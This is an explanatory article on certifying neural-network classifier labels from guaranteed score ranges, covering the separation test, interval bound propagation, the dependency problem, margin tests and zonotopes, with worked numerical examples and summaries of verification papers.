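# Overlapping score ranges in multi-class classification: when a label is certified and when it may be wrong

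## When do score ranges settle a classifier's label?

A multi-class classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat", "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers in current use are neural networks. For each input, the network computes one number per class, called the score or logit of that class, and the program returns the class with the highest score. Many systems then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, usually in a way that preserves their order, so the top class doesn't change. The true label is the class the input really belongs to, which in tests is normally the label the dataset's makers recorded.

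A single run gives the prediction when the input and the network are both known exactly. Finding the prediction is harder when either is uncertain. Sensors add noise, and attackers can alter inputs deliberately. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, describes changes that flip the predicted class but are too small to see on a display or hear through a loudspeaker. Anyone relying on the classifier would want to know whether the label holds for every input that might plausibly have arrived, not only the one that did.

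Any such guarantee needs a defined uncertainty set, which is all the inputs, or all the models, for which the claim has to be true. In image classification, the set usually contains every image made by changing each pixel value of one image by at most a fixed amount, written ε (epsilon). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, measure ε on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs, one of their settings is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value move up or down by eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and each number can take up to 17 values. The number of distinct images in that one uncertainty set can therefore have about 3,780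 digits, which is too many for any program to try one at a time.

Testing a few well-chosen images does not settle the label either. Gowal and colleagues attacked a small network that reads handwritten digits with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. With ε = 0.1, they ran the search for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image found, an eight, as an eight. An exhaustive search, which is practical only for small networks, then found another image in the same set that the network classified as a two.

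The uncertainty can also lie in the model. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes networks that store each weight as an interval instead of a single number, so even an exact input produces a range of scores for each class. The reasoning in the rest of this section applies to both kinds of uncertainty, and "case" below means one input or one model from the uncertainty set.

A score range is a lower and an upper bound on one class's score over the whole uncertainty set. The range is sound if it contains every value that can occur, though it may also contain values that cannot. Programs usually compute these ranges by propagating bounds through the network layer by layer. Everything below assumes that the ranges are sound, whichever method produced them.

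Verifiers, the programs that try to prove a claim about a network's outputs over an uncertainty set or to find a counterexample, are also called sound if they never certify a false claim. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the scoring rules of the annual competition for these tools. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

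### The separation test

Write L(k) and U(k) for the lower and upper bound on the score of class k. The separation test for a label y is a single condition:

L(y) > U(k) for every class k other than y.

If the ranges are sound and the condition holds, the classifier predicts y in every case in the uncertainty set. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, state this as a theorem within their framework for Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The argument is short enough to give in full. Pick any case from the uncertainty set and any class k other than y. Soundness means that the score of y in this case is at least L(y), and that the score of k is at most U(k). By the condition, L(y) is greater than U(k). So

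score of y ≥ L(y) > U(k) ≥ score of k,

and y has the higher score. Since k could have been any other class, y has the highest score of all; and since the case could have been any member of the set, y has the highest score throughout. The label y is then a certified label.

The test is useful because it reduces a claim about a practically endless collection of images to a comparison of one lower bound with a few upper bounds (nine for a ten-class problem). Two labels can never both pass, because each would have to outscore the other. If the uncertainty set contains the original input, as it does when the pixels may change by up to ε, the certified label must be the one the classifier gives that input.

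Suppose three classes have the score ranges A [4, 5], B [1, 3] and C [0.5, 2]. The test certifies A because its lowest possible score, 4, is higher than the highest possible scores of B and C, which are 3 and 2. The ranges of B and C overlap between 1 and 2, so either class could come second, but this doesn't affect the prediction because overlap matters only when it involves the top-scoring class.

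The inequality has to be strict. Suppose the ranges were A [3, 5] and B [1, 3]. If the test used "at least" instead of "greater than", A would pass, since its lower bound equals B's upper bound. But the bounds allow both classes to score exactly 3. The program would then break the tie by some convention, such as returning whichever class comes first in its list. If that convention favours B, the program returns B even though the test certified A.

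Published definitions differ on how to treat ties. The specification in Gowal and colleagues requires only that no other class score higher than the true one, so a tie satisfies it. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves the strict version: a class has the highest score throughout the set, with no ties, exactly when the largest value of every other class's score minus its own is below zero. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) counts a tie as a change of label. Exact ties are presumably rare in a trained network, whose scores run to many decimal places, so the choice should seldom change a measured result. It does change what is proved, and the strict inequality gives a guarantee that holds under any convention for ties.

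### Which labels remain possible

When the test fails for every label, the bounds may still rule out some classes. Class k cannot have the highest score if some other class j has L(j) > U(k), because j then always outscores k. The possible labels are therefore the classes whose upper bound is at least the largest lower bound among all classes.

Now let the ranges be A [2, 5], B [1, 3] and C [0.5, 1.5]. A has the largest lower bound, 2. C's upper bound of 1.5 is below that, so C is excluded even though its range overlaps B's between 1 and 1.5. B's upper bound of 3 is at least 2, so A and B both remain possible. No label passes the separation test, because A's lower bound of 2 does not exceed B's upper bound of 3, and B's lower bound of 1 does not exceed A's upper bound of 5.

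The list of possible labels always includes the class with the largest lower bound, because that class's upper bound is at least as high. A label is therefore certified exactly when it is the only possible one. If y is the only class on the list, it must have the largest lower bound, and every other class must have an upper bound below y's lower bound, which is the separation test. A class whose upper bound exactly equals the largest lower bound remains possible, so such a tie prevents certification.

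The rule is older than its use on neural networks. Decision theorists call it interval dominance, and Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, describes it for choices between options whose expected gain is known only as a range. One of his examples is a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. A bet that pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails then has an expected gain between 1.25 and 2.30. Another option pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. The rule eliminates the bet because even its highest possible expected gain is less than 2.35. Replacing options with classes and expected gains with scores gives the rule for possible labels.

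*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) derives a similar elimination rule for uncertainty about the model. The uncertainty set contains every model that agrees with a collection of labelled examples and whose outputs change with the input no faster than a fixed rate. For each class, the method computes an upper bound on how far any of these models could put that class ahead of the others. If the bound is negative, no model in the set predicts the class, so the method rules it out, even if the models predict different classes among those that remain.

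A class is called "possible" when the bounds have not ruled it out, so B may be possible even if the classifier never returns it. B comes top only if its score is higher than A's in the same case, and the two separate ranges don't show whether that ever happens. Comparing the scores by their difference in each case can sometimes certify A even though the ranges overlap.

### Verdicts against a true label

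A test also has a true label to compare with the classifier's prediction, and the comparison gives one of three verdicts. The two sets of ranges above are enough to produce all three.

Suppose the score ranges are A [2, 5], B [1, 3] and C [0.5, 1.5]. These bounds rule out C as the top class, because its highest possible score is below A's lowest, but they leave open whether A or B comes top. If the true label is A or B, the decision is therefore uncertified. If the true label is C, the classifier's prediction is wrong everywhere in the uncertainty set, so the decision is certified wrong, even though the bounds do not determine whether the prediction will be A or B.

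| Verdict | Condition on the bounds, where t is the true label | What the bounds prove | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified correct | L(t) > U(k) for every other class k | The classifier predicts t in every case | A [4, 5], B [1, 3], C [0.5, 2]; truth is A |
| Certified wrong | U(t) < L(k) for at least one other class k | The classifier never predicts t | A [2, 5], B [1, 3], C [0.5, 1.5]; truth is C |
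| Uncertified | L(t) ≤ U(k) for at least one other class k, and U(t) ≥ L(k) for every other class k | Neither of the above | A [2, 5], B [1, 3], C [0.5, 1.5]; truth is A or B |

If the score ranges are sound, every decision meets exactly one of the three conditions, depending on its list of possible labels. The decision is certified correct if the true label is the only one on the list, certified wrong if the true label is not on the list, and uncertified if the list contains the true label and at least one other.

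A certified label can still be wrong. If the score ranges are A [4, 5], B [1, 3] and C [0.5, 2] and the true label is B, the classifier will always answer A, which is incorrect. The separation test cannot detect this error because it does not use the true label. Papers differ in which label they test. George and colleagues apply the inequality to the label predicted for the original input, which guarantees that the prediction is stable. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, a comparison of networks built from learnable curves, apply it to the true class, which guarantees that the prediction is correct. Outside a test the true label is unknown, so a running system can report only whether it has certified a label or left it uncertified.

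All three verdicts assume that the true label is the same throughout the uncertainty set. This seems safe for small ε, because shifting each pixel by a few steps of brightness does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The assumption is harder to justify for larger sets.

### What "uncertified" leaves open

An uncertified decision means that the bounds were not enough to prove the label, though the classifier often still labels the original image correctly. A decision can be uncertified for at least three reasons. The classifier may give the true label in some cases and another label in others, so the doubt is real. The bounds may also be too loose to show that it gives the true label in every case, or that it never does.

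Score bounds are usually loose because finding exactly which scores can occur takes too much computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes how certification methods replace the exact set of reachable outputs with a larger, more tractable set that contains it. The resulting ranges are sound, but they can include scores that no case produces.

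In the running example, suppose that the true label is A, that A's scores actually run from 3.5 to 5 over the uncertainty set, and that a low-compute method reports the range [2, 5]. That range is sound, but it overlaps B's range of [1, 3], so B remains possible and the decision is uncertified, even though A scores higher than B in every case. For the same network and image, a more precise method that reported [3.5, 5] would certify A.

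Widening a range can lower L(y) or raise U(k), and either change makes the separation test harder to pass. A loose but sound range can therefore prevent certification, but it cannot produce a false certificate. The same is true for certified wrong, which also requires one range not to overlap another. Replacing a sound range with a tighter sound range may certify a previously uncertified decision as correct or wrong, but it cannot turn certified correct into certified wrong.

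A small experiment by George and colleagues shows that whether a label is certified depends on how tightly the verifier bounds the scores, as well as on the classifier. They applied methods of increasing precision to 30 verification problems about networks that read handwritten digits. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer, proved none of the 30 claims. A method that also tracks how each value depends on the input proved 6. An optimised version of that method, run outside the Lean checker, reported proofs for 13. If the optimised bounds are right, IBP failed to prove at least 13 true claims. Some of the other 17 may be false, and some may be provable with a better method. Thirty problems are too few to rank the methods in general.

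Verifiers that search for counterexamples can remove part of the ambiguity. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool that reports a claim as violated must supply an input for which the claim fails. For robustness, this is an input in the uncertainty set to which the network gives a different label. Such an input proves that the prediction can be wrong, but it does not make the decision certified wrong, because the network may still give the true label to other inputs in the set.

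### Certified accuracy

To summarise a whole test, researchers count. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are certified correct:

certified accuracy = (number of test inputs for which L(t) > U(k) for every k other than t) ÷ (number of test inputs).

Meymani and Razavi-Far define the measure in this form for IBP. Brau and colleagues call it "certified robust accuracy", while *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses "verified robust accuracy" for the percentage of test points that a model classifies correctly and its certifier proves robust.

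The formula gives an input one point if it is certified correct and none otherwise, so it treats uncertified inputs the same as certified wrong ones. Suppose a test of 100 inputs has 70 certified correct, 10 certified wrong and 20 uncertified. The certified accuracy is 70%, but the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly throughout the uncertainty set could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 70% if the classifier mislabels every uncertified input somewhere in the set, and 90% if it mislabels none of them. Reporting all three counts would let a reader work out both ends of that range, whereas certified accuracy alone gives only the lower end.

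Gowal and colleagues report a verified error rate rather than a certified accuracy. They gave an exact solver ten minutes per image and, if time ran out, used an approximate method that needs less computation. If that also failed, they counted the image as attackable, and they note that the reported error may therefore exceed the real one. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) makes the same point about verifiers that rely on approximate bounds. It adds that a network trained with one kind of approximation can look less robust when a verifier uses another. This makes certified accuracies hard to compare unless the same verifier produced them.

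Attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs it labels correctly in every case the uncertainty set allows. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and the share of inputs that AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, failed to break. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because no attack within the uncertainty set can succeed against an input certified as correct. Robust accuracy lies between the two, and the gap consists of inputs that AutoAttack failed to break but that were not certified.

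Even a simple model can leave some correct labels uncertified. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier* reports that a network that classifies small pictures of clothing had 89.1% accuracy on unaltered images, with 83.65% certified at ε = 0.25. The difference, about 5.5 percentage points, is the share of images that the network classified correctly but the certifier could not certify.

George and colleagues tested an even simpler model, a linear classifier for handwritten digits on 8 × 8 pixel images, with ε = 0.02. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and their checker certified 318. The checker's test, as they state it, concerns the predicted label, so some of the 11 misclassified images could be among the 318. At least 31 correctly classified images were therefore not certified. Certified accuracy, as defined by the formula above, is between 307 and 318 out of 360 (85.3% to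 88.3%), compared with an ordinary accuracy of 96.9%.

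## How are guaranteed score ranges computed?

A classifier computes each score through a series of additions, multiplications and simple functions of one variable. A program can therefore find a sound range for the score by starting from the input ranges and finding a sound range for the result of each step. The rules for each step come from interval arithmetic, which engineers have long used to track measurement and rounding errors.

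### Rules for sums and products

Suppose u lies in [a, b] and v lies in [c, d]. Then:

- u + v lies in [a + c, b + d]
- u − v lies in [a − d, b − c]
- u × v lies between the smallest and the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd

The difference is lowest when u is as low and v is as high as possible, which is why a pairs with d. For the product, if v is fixed, the product changes linearly as u moves from a to b, so its extreme values occur at the ends of u's range. The same holds for v, so only the four products of endpoints need checking. If one factor is a constant, there are only two products to check. For example, multiplying [1, 2] by −3 gives [−6, −3], with the ends swapped because the constant is negative.

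These ranges are exact if u and v can vary independently. Otherwise, they are still sound but may be wider than necessary, which causes most of the method's problems.

### Interval bound propagation

IBP applies the rules to whole layers of a network. A typical layer starts with an affine step, which multiplies the incoming values by a matrix of weights, W, and adds a list of constants, b, called biases. (Convolutions, common in image classifiers, are also affine.) An activation step then applies a function to each resulting number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

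For the affine step, Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width:

μ = (L + U) / 2 and r = (U − L) / 2

new centre = W μ + b

new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. An incoming value can differ from its centre by at most its radius, which changes the weighted sum by at most |w| times that radius, where w is the value's weight. The sum changes most when all the incoming values push it in the same direction, so the new radius is the total of these maximum changes. The bias shifts the range without widening it. The new lower and upper bounds are the new centre minus and plus the new radius.

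The activation step is easier. If the function never decreases, as with ReLU and the S-shaped tanh and sigmoid functions, its lowest value over a range is at the lower end and its highest is at the upper end, so the program only has to apply the function to both ends. A function that dips before it rises may have its lowest value inside the range, so the program also has to check the turning point.

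If the ranges entering a layer are sound, meaning they contain every value that can occur, the ranges leaving it are sound too. The input ranges are sound because they come directly from the uncertainty set, so the score ranges are also sound, provided rounding errors don't make them exclude possible values.

Gowal and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computation as two forward passes (ordinary runs of the network), because each affine step takes one multiplication by W for the centre and one by |W| for the radius. Tracking the lower and upper ends directly through the affine step would take four multiplications, so the program switches to centre and radius for that step and back again for the activation. The amount of computation does not depend on ε, which sets the size of the uncertainty set.

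*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the same rule for the first layer, with |W| · ε as the "edge length" of the resulting box. This is actually half the edge length, since the box extends that far on each side of its centre. Using |W| · ε as the full width would make the ranges half as wide as they should be, and so unsound.

### A worked network

A network with two inputs and three classes is small enough to follow by hand. The input x1 lies in [0.5, 1.5] and x2 lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. There are two hidden values,

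h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

and three scores:

A = h1 + h2 + 1, B = h1 + 0.5 h2, C = 1.5.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 | [0.5, 1.5] |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| x1 − x2 | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| h1 | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| A | 3 | 2 | [1, 5] |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | [0, 3] |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | [1.5, 1.5] |

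The minus sign in x1 − x2 affects the centre but not the radius, because the program uses |W| to compute the radius. ReLU changes nothing in this network, since neither sum can be negative. For A, the radii of h1 and h2 add up to 2. For B, the weight of 0.5 halves the contribution of h2, so the radius is 1.5.

At the central input, where x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, A scores 3 and the other two classes score 1.5 each, so the classifier predicts A. But A's range overlaps both of the other ranges. The largest lower bound is C's 1.5, and every class has an upper bound of at least 1.5, so IBP has not ruled out any of the three labels.

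### The dependency problem

A can never reach 5, because h1 and h2 would both have to be 2. For h1 to be 2, x1 must be 1.5 and x2 must be 0.5, but for h2 to be 2, x2 must be −0.5. For the same reason, A can never reach the lower bound of 1.

The exact range takes a line of algebra. Because ReLU changes nothing here,

A = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) + 1 = 2 x1 + 1,

so A runs from 2 to 4. The input x2 cancels out. In the same way B equals 1.5 x1 + 0.5 x2, which runs from 0.5 to 2.5. IBP made A's range twice as wide as it should be and B's half as wide again.

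When an uncertain quantity appears more than once in a calculation, interval arithmetic treats each appearance as if it could vary on its own, which can make the computed range too wide. This is called the dependency problem. For example, x − x is always zero, but for x in [0, 1] the subtraction rule gives [−1, 1]. If every uncertain quantity appears only once and the function has no jumps, the computed range is exact, as it is for x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 in the table. The excess width arises one layer later, where the program combines two numbers that depend on the same inputs.

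The pairs (h1, h2) that can occur in the hidden layer fill a diamond with corners at (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). IBP passes on only the separate ranges of h1 and h2, which describe the whole square from (0, 0) to (2, 2), with twice the diamond's area. IBP's extreme values for A come from two corners of the square that lie outside the diamond.

Even the exact ranges would not certify A in this network. They rule out C, whose score of 1.5 is below A's new lower bound of 2, but the ranges for A and B still overlap between 2 and 2.5. Determining whether A always scores higher than B requires comparing the two scores on the same input.

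A program can reduce the excess by cutting the uncertainty set into smaller boxes, running IBP on each, and keeping the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. Cutting the range of x2 in half gives [1.5, 4.5] for A. Cutting it into four gives [1.75, 4.25], and further cuts bring the result as close to [2, 4] as needed. But the amount of computation grows with the number of boxes. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2 to the power 3,072 boxes, a number with 925 digits, so a verifier has to split selectively.

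### How the excess grows with depth

Suppose for a moment that every activation passes its value on unchanged, as ReLU does in the worked network. Two layers with weights W1 and W2 then act like a single layer with weights W2 W1, and the two ways of computing the radius are easy to compare:

exact radius = |W2 W1| r

IBP radius = |W2| |W1| r

The exact formula adds the weights of all the routes from an input to an output, then takes the absolute value of the sum. IBP takes absolute values first, so routes that should cancel are added together. In the worked network, x2 reaches A by two routes, with weight +1 through h1 and −1 through h2. The exact total is 0, but IBP gives 2. If a network had only positive weights, no routes would cancel, and under the same assumption about its activations, IBP's ranges would be no wider than the exact ones.

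Each further layer can repeat the mistake on ranges that are already too wide. For example, every layer of a deeper network might replace a pair of values (u, v) with (u + v, u − v), with biases large enough that every ReLU leaves its value unchanged. If both inputs have ranges of width 1, the widths change as follows.

| Layers | Exact width | IBP width | IBP ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
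| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |

The excess factor doubles every two layers. It would quadruple with four values per layer and a matching pattern of signs, so wider layers can also increase the excess. The example is deliberately unfavorable. In a real network the weights seldom cancel so neatly, and ReLU narrows many ranges, turning [−3, 1] into [0, 1] and [−3, −1] into exactly 0. Still, Gowal and colleagues accept that IBP's bounds are often loose for an arbitrary network, and they get good results by training networks to suit IBP.

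### Uncertain weights

When the weights are uncertain as well as the inputs, the affine step multiplies one range by another, and the four-corner rule applies. Take a weight in [0.9, 1.1] and an input in [0.5, 1.5]. The corner products are 0.45, 1.35, 0.55 and 1.65, so

[0.9, 1.1] × [0.5, 1.5] = [0.45, 1.65].

If all four first-layer weights of the worked network are uncertain by 0.1 in either direction and the input is exactly x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both hidden values lie in [0.9, 1.1]. A then lies in [2.8, 3.2] and B in [1.35, 1.65], while C is still 1.5. A's whole range is above the other scores, so A is the certified label for every model in the set. If the inputs also vary over their original ranges, x2 contributes between −0.55 and 0.55 to each hidden unit's sum. Each sum then lies in [−0.1, 2.2], which ReLU trims to [0, 2.2]. A now lies in [1, 5.4] and B in [0, 3.3]. These ranges overlap,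 so no label is certified.

Checking four products for every weight is slow on hardware built for multiplying matrices. A slightly looser rule avoids it. If the weight has centre m and radius s, and the input has centre μ and radius r, the product has

centre m μ and radius |m| r + s (|μ| + r).

For the example, this gives a centre of 1 and a radius of 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.65, so the range is [0.35, 1.65]. The lower end is a little too low, but the range is still sound. A program can apply the rule to whole matrices at once. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBP with uncertain weights takes at most as much computation as four forward passes.

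The dependency problem also arises when weights are uncertain. A convolution uses the same few weights at every position in an image, but interval arithmetic treats each weight as if it could have a different value at each position.

### Keeping a model's accuracy through updates

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at an old one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a range for each weight such that every model with all its weights in range keeps a required accuracy on the old task. Later training can then use any data and any method, as long as the program moves each weight that leaves its range back to the nearest end.

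To check a box, they run IBP on held-out examples from the old task, using a range for each weight. The share of examples whose true class passes the separation test is a lower bound on the accuracy of every model in the box. They use an optimiser to enlarge the box while trying to keep this bound above the required accuracy, then certify the resulting box with a final check.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, split into five successive tasks of two digits each, using a network with two small convolutional layers and one further layer. When the network had to tell apart all the digits seen so far, its average accuracy was competitive with that of methods that give no guarantee. For colour photographs, they trained all of a much larger network, ResNet18, on the first task, then changed only its last layer. For text, they similarly trained a single layer on the fixed outputs of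 one of five language models. They trained it to detect hate speech in one dataset, then updated it on each of five others. The boxes guaranteed a useful accuracy on the original dataset, sometimes with slightly worse performance on the new one.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that IBP becomes looser as networks get deeper and wider, and that ranges in the early layers add disproportionately to the final width. This is probably why the larger models got ranges only in their last layer. In a deep network, the largest certifiable box may leave the early layers almost no room to change.

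A large box can still be of little use. In one experiment on the digits, accuracy on the second task was only 20% when the optimiser only maximised the size of the box. Freezing 82.5% of the weights, chosen using some examples from the second task, raised the average to 73%, though the results varied a good deal over the 15 runs. Without such examples, the best average was 39%.

The guarantee strictly covers only the held-out examples. For new data from the same source, the guaranteed accuracy is lower and holds only with a stated level of confidence. With 1,000 independent examples, the formula from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtracts 3.9 percentage points from the certified accuracy for a guarantee at 95% confidence. This is valid only if those examples were not used to choose the box.

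### Adding up the probability of safe models

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. A model drawn from this distribution therefore has some probability of giving an input its true label throughout the uncertainty set. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower bound on that probability for federated learning, in which several clients train on their own data and a server averages their models.

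The method draws a set of weights at random, builds a box around it, and uses the four-corner rule to compute score ranges over all the weights in the box and all the allowed inputs. If the true class passes the separation test, the whole box counts as safe. In the paper's experiments, a tie would also pass. The bound is the sum of the probabilities of safe boxes that don't overlap.

The boxes must be narrow enough for IBP to succeed, yet wide enough to contain a reasonable share of the probability. The more weights a network has, the wider the boxes must be to contain that share. The smallest network in the study has about 51,000 weights and biases. A box reaching three standard deviations either side of the average has a 99.7% chance of containing each one, but the chance that it contains all 51,000 is far below one in a trillion. At five standard deviations, that chance is about 97%. Boxes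 centred on a random draw, as in this study, have to be wider still.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested networks with one or two hidden layers on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, with two, three or five clients. When they built the boxes directly in the distribution of the combined model, the average certified probability was between 72.05% and 91.39%, depending on the dataset, the network and the way of combining the clients' models. They also had each client build its own boxes. The server then averaged these boxes and checked them again, because two safe boxes can average to an unsafe one. With this method, the average certified probability was between 22.51% and 46.89%, and the drop was larger with more clients.

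These figures come from very mild conditions. The inputs could change by ε = 0.001, about a quarter of the step between two neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The researchers set the standard deviation of every weight to 0.00001 by hand after training. They describe the work as a controlled study of how averaging affects certificates, and the percentages do not measure the safety of a realistic Bayesian model.

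### Covering memory errors

Many devices store a network's weights as 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers, a practice called quantization. An attacker who can disturb the memory chip may flip one of those bits, changing a weight. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give the example of a 4-bit weight stored as −1, which a single bit flip can turn into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The range [−5, 7] contains the original value and these four, plus eight whole numbers that no single flip produces.

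Replacing the weight with this range lets one calculation cover every possible flip. Zhang and colleagues bound each value in the network by linear expressions in earlier values instead of using IBP. This preserves some of the dependence that IBP discards. If the proof fails, they split the weight's range and try again. If that also fails, they pass the problem to an exact solver.

On networks for handwritten digits, they sampled weights and biases and proved roughly 95% to 99% of them safe, depending on the number of bits and the allowed change to the image. For 8-bit networks, this took 14.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 488.2 hours for checking each flip separately. The ranges include values that no flip can produce, but this changed few results. Even without the repeated splitting, at most 0.59% of the sampled parameters were proved safe by separate checks but left undecided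 by ranges.

A network can be unsafe even when most of its weights are safe, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable weight. Zhang and colleagues also examined small networks that choose between five pieces of advice for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. For each property they checked, at least 98% of the parameters were safe on average. Yet of 165 problems, the tool found a successful attack in 133 and proved safety in only 14. The other 18 timed out after an hour.

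All these results assume that the attacker changes a single parameter. The largest network for which Zhang and colleagues give complete results has five hidden layers of 100 values each and about 130,000 parameters. For that network, 54 of the 360 problems timed out. Covering changes to two of its parameters would mean considering about 8.4 billion pairs.

Quantization also changes a network's weights slightly, without any attacker, by rounding them to fewer bits. The new weights are known, but not how far they can shift the scores. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) bounds this shift by propagating zonotopes through the original and the quantized network and taking the difference. A zonotope expresses each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. In the worked network, with unknowns p and q, x1 is 1 + 0.5p and x2 is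 0.5q. Then h1 is 1 + 0.5p + 0.5q, h2 is 1 + 0.5p − 0.5q, and A is 3 + p. Because q cancels, the range of A is exactly [2, 4].

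## Can the label be certain although the ranges overlap?

The label can be certain even when the ranges overlap, because two classes need not reach their extreme scores on the same input. In the previous section's example network, the exact range of A is [2, 4] and that of B is [0.5, 2.5], so they overlap between 2 and 2.5. But A scores 2 only when x1 is 0.5, and B then scores at most 1. B scores 2.5 only when x1 is 1.5 and x2 is 0.5, and A then scores 4. A is ahead in both cases, and the next few paragraphs show that it is ahead on every allowed input.

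Tighter ranges would never have shown this, because both ranges are already exact. What they leave out is which scores occur together.

### The margin test

The margin of class y over class k is the score of y minus the score of k, with both scores taken from the same input and the same model. Write m(y, k) for its lowest value over the uncertainty set. The margin test certifies y if

m(y, k) > 0 for every class k other than y.

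If the condition holds, y outscores every rival on every input in the set, so the classifier always predicts y. The converse also holds for the usual pixel ranges. A network's scores change continuously with its input, and the set includes its own edges, so the lowest margin occurs at some actual input. If y wins everywhere without ties, that margin is positive. The test therefore certifies y whenever y always wins without ties, provided the lowest margins are exact.

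A program normally has only a lower bound on each margin, and a positive lower bound is enough. The separation test supplies one such bound, since

score of y − score of k ≥ L(y) − U(k).

For A and B, the exact ranges give 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, although the lowest margin that really occurs is 1.

Margins also shorten the list of possible labels, because a class cannot have the highest score if another class always has a positive margin over it. This rule can fail to exclude a class that never has the highest score. For example, if A beats B only on one half of the inputs and C beats B only on the other half, no single margin excludes B. A program can still exclude B by dividing the uncertainty set and testing each part.

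### Folding the subtraction into the last layer

The simplest way to improve on separate ranges is to subtract the scores before computing any range. The last layer of a classifier is usually affine, so the difference between two scores is also an affine function of the hidden values. In the worked network,

A − B = (h1 + h2 + 1) − (h1 + 0.5 h2) = 0.5 h2 + 1.

h1 cancels out of A − B. IBP gives h2 the range [0, 2], so A − B lies in [1, 2] and B can never have the highest score.

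In general, let w(y) and w(k) be the last-layer weights of the two classes, and r the list of radii of the hidden values. The two ways of bounding the margin then have these radii:

radius from separate ranges = (|w(y)| + |w(k)|) r

radius after folding = |w(y) − w(k)| r

The second radius can never be larger than the first. In the example, the first is 3.5 and the second is 0.5. Gowal and colleagues call this step eliding the last layer. It needs no extra computation when a program tests one label, because in a ten-class problem nine rows of weight differences replace ten rows of weights. Listing all the possible labels takes more work, because ten classes form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

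Folding does not settle C. Its score is the constant 1.5, so

A − C = h1 + h2 − 0.5,

and IBP's separate ranges for h1 and h2 still allow both to be 0. The lower bound is −0.5. The excess comes from the hidden layer, where IBP has already lost the connection between h1 and h2, and subtracting scores one layer later cannot restore it. Writing the hidden values in terms of the inputs does:

A − C = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 0.5 = 2 x1 − 0.5.

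Since x1 is at least 0.5, this margin is at least 0.5. A is therefore the certified label.

| Method | Lower bound on A − B | Lower bound on A − C |
|---|---|---|
| Separate IBP ranges | −2 | −0.5 |
| Separate exact ranges | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| IBP with the subtraction folded in | 1 | −0.5 |
| Scores written in terms of the inputs | 1 | 0.5 |

Margins also settle a case that the previous section left unresolved, in which the four first-layer weights can vary by 0.1 along with the inputs. A − B is still at least 1, because h2 is never negative. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so h1 + h2 is at least the sum of the two ReLU inputs. That sum gives x1 a weight of at least 1.8 and x2 a weight between −0.2 and 0.2, so it is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and A − C is at least 0.3. Both margins are positive, so every allowed model labels every allowed input A.

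### Zonotopes

Zonotopes automate this bookkeeping. With the shared unknowns p and q, each between −1 and 1, the scores of the worked network are

A = 3 + p, B = 1.5 + 0.75p + 0.25q, C = 1.5.

Subtracting the scores before taking the range gives A − B = 1.5 + 0.25p − 0.25q, which lies in [1, 2], and A − C = 1.5 + p, which lies in [0.5, 2.5]. The subtraction adds no error because affine steps are exact in this form.

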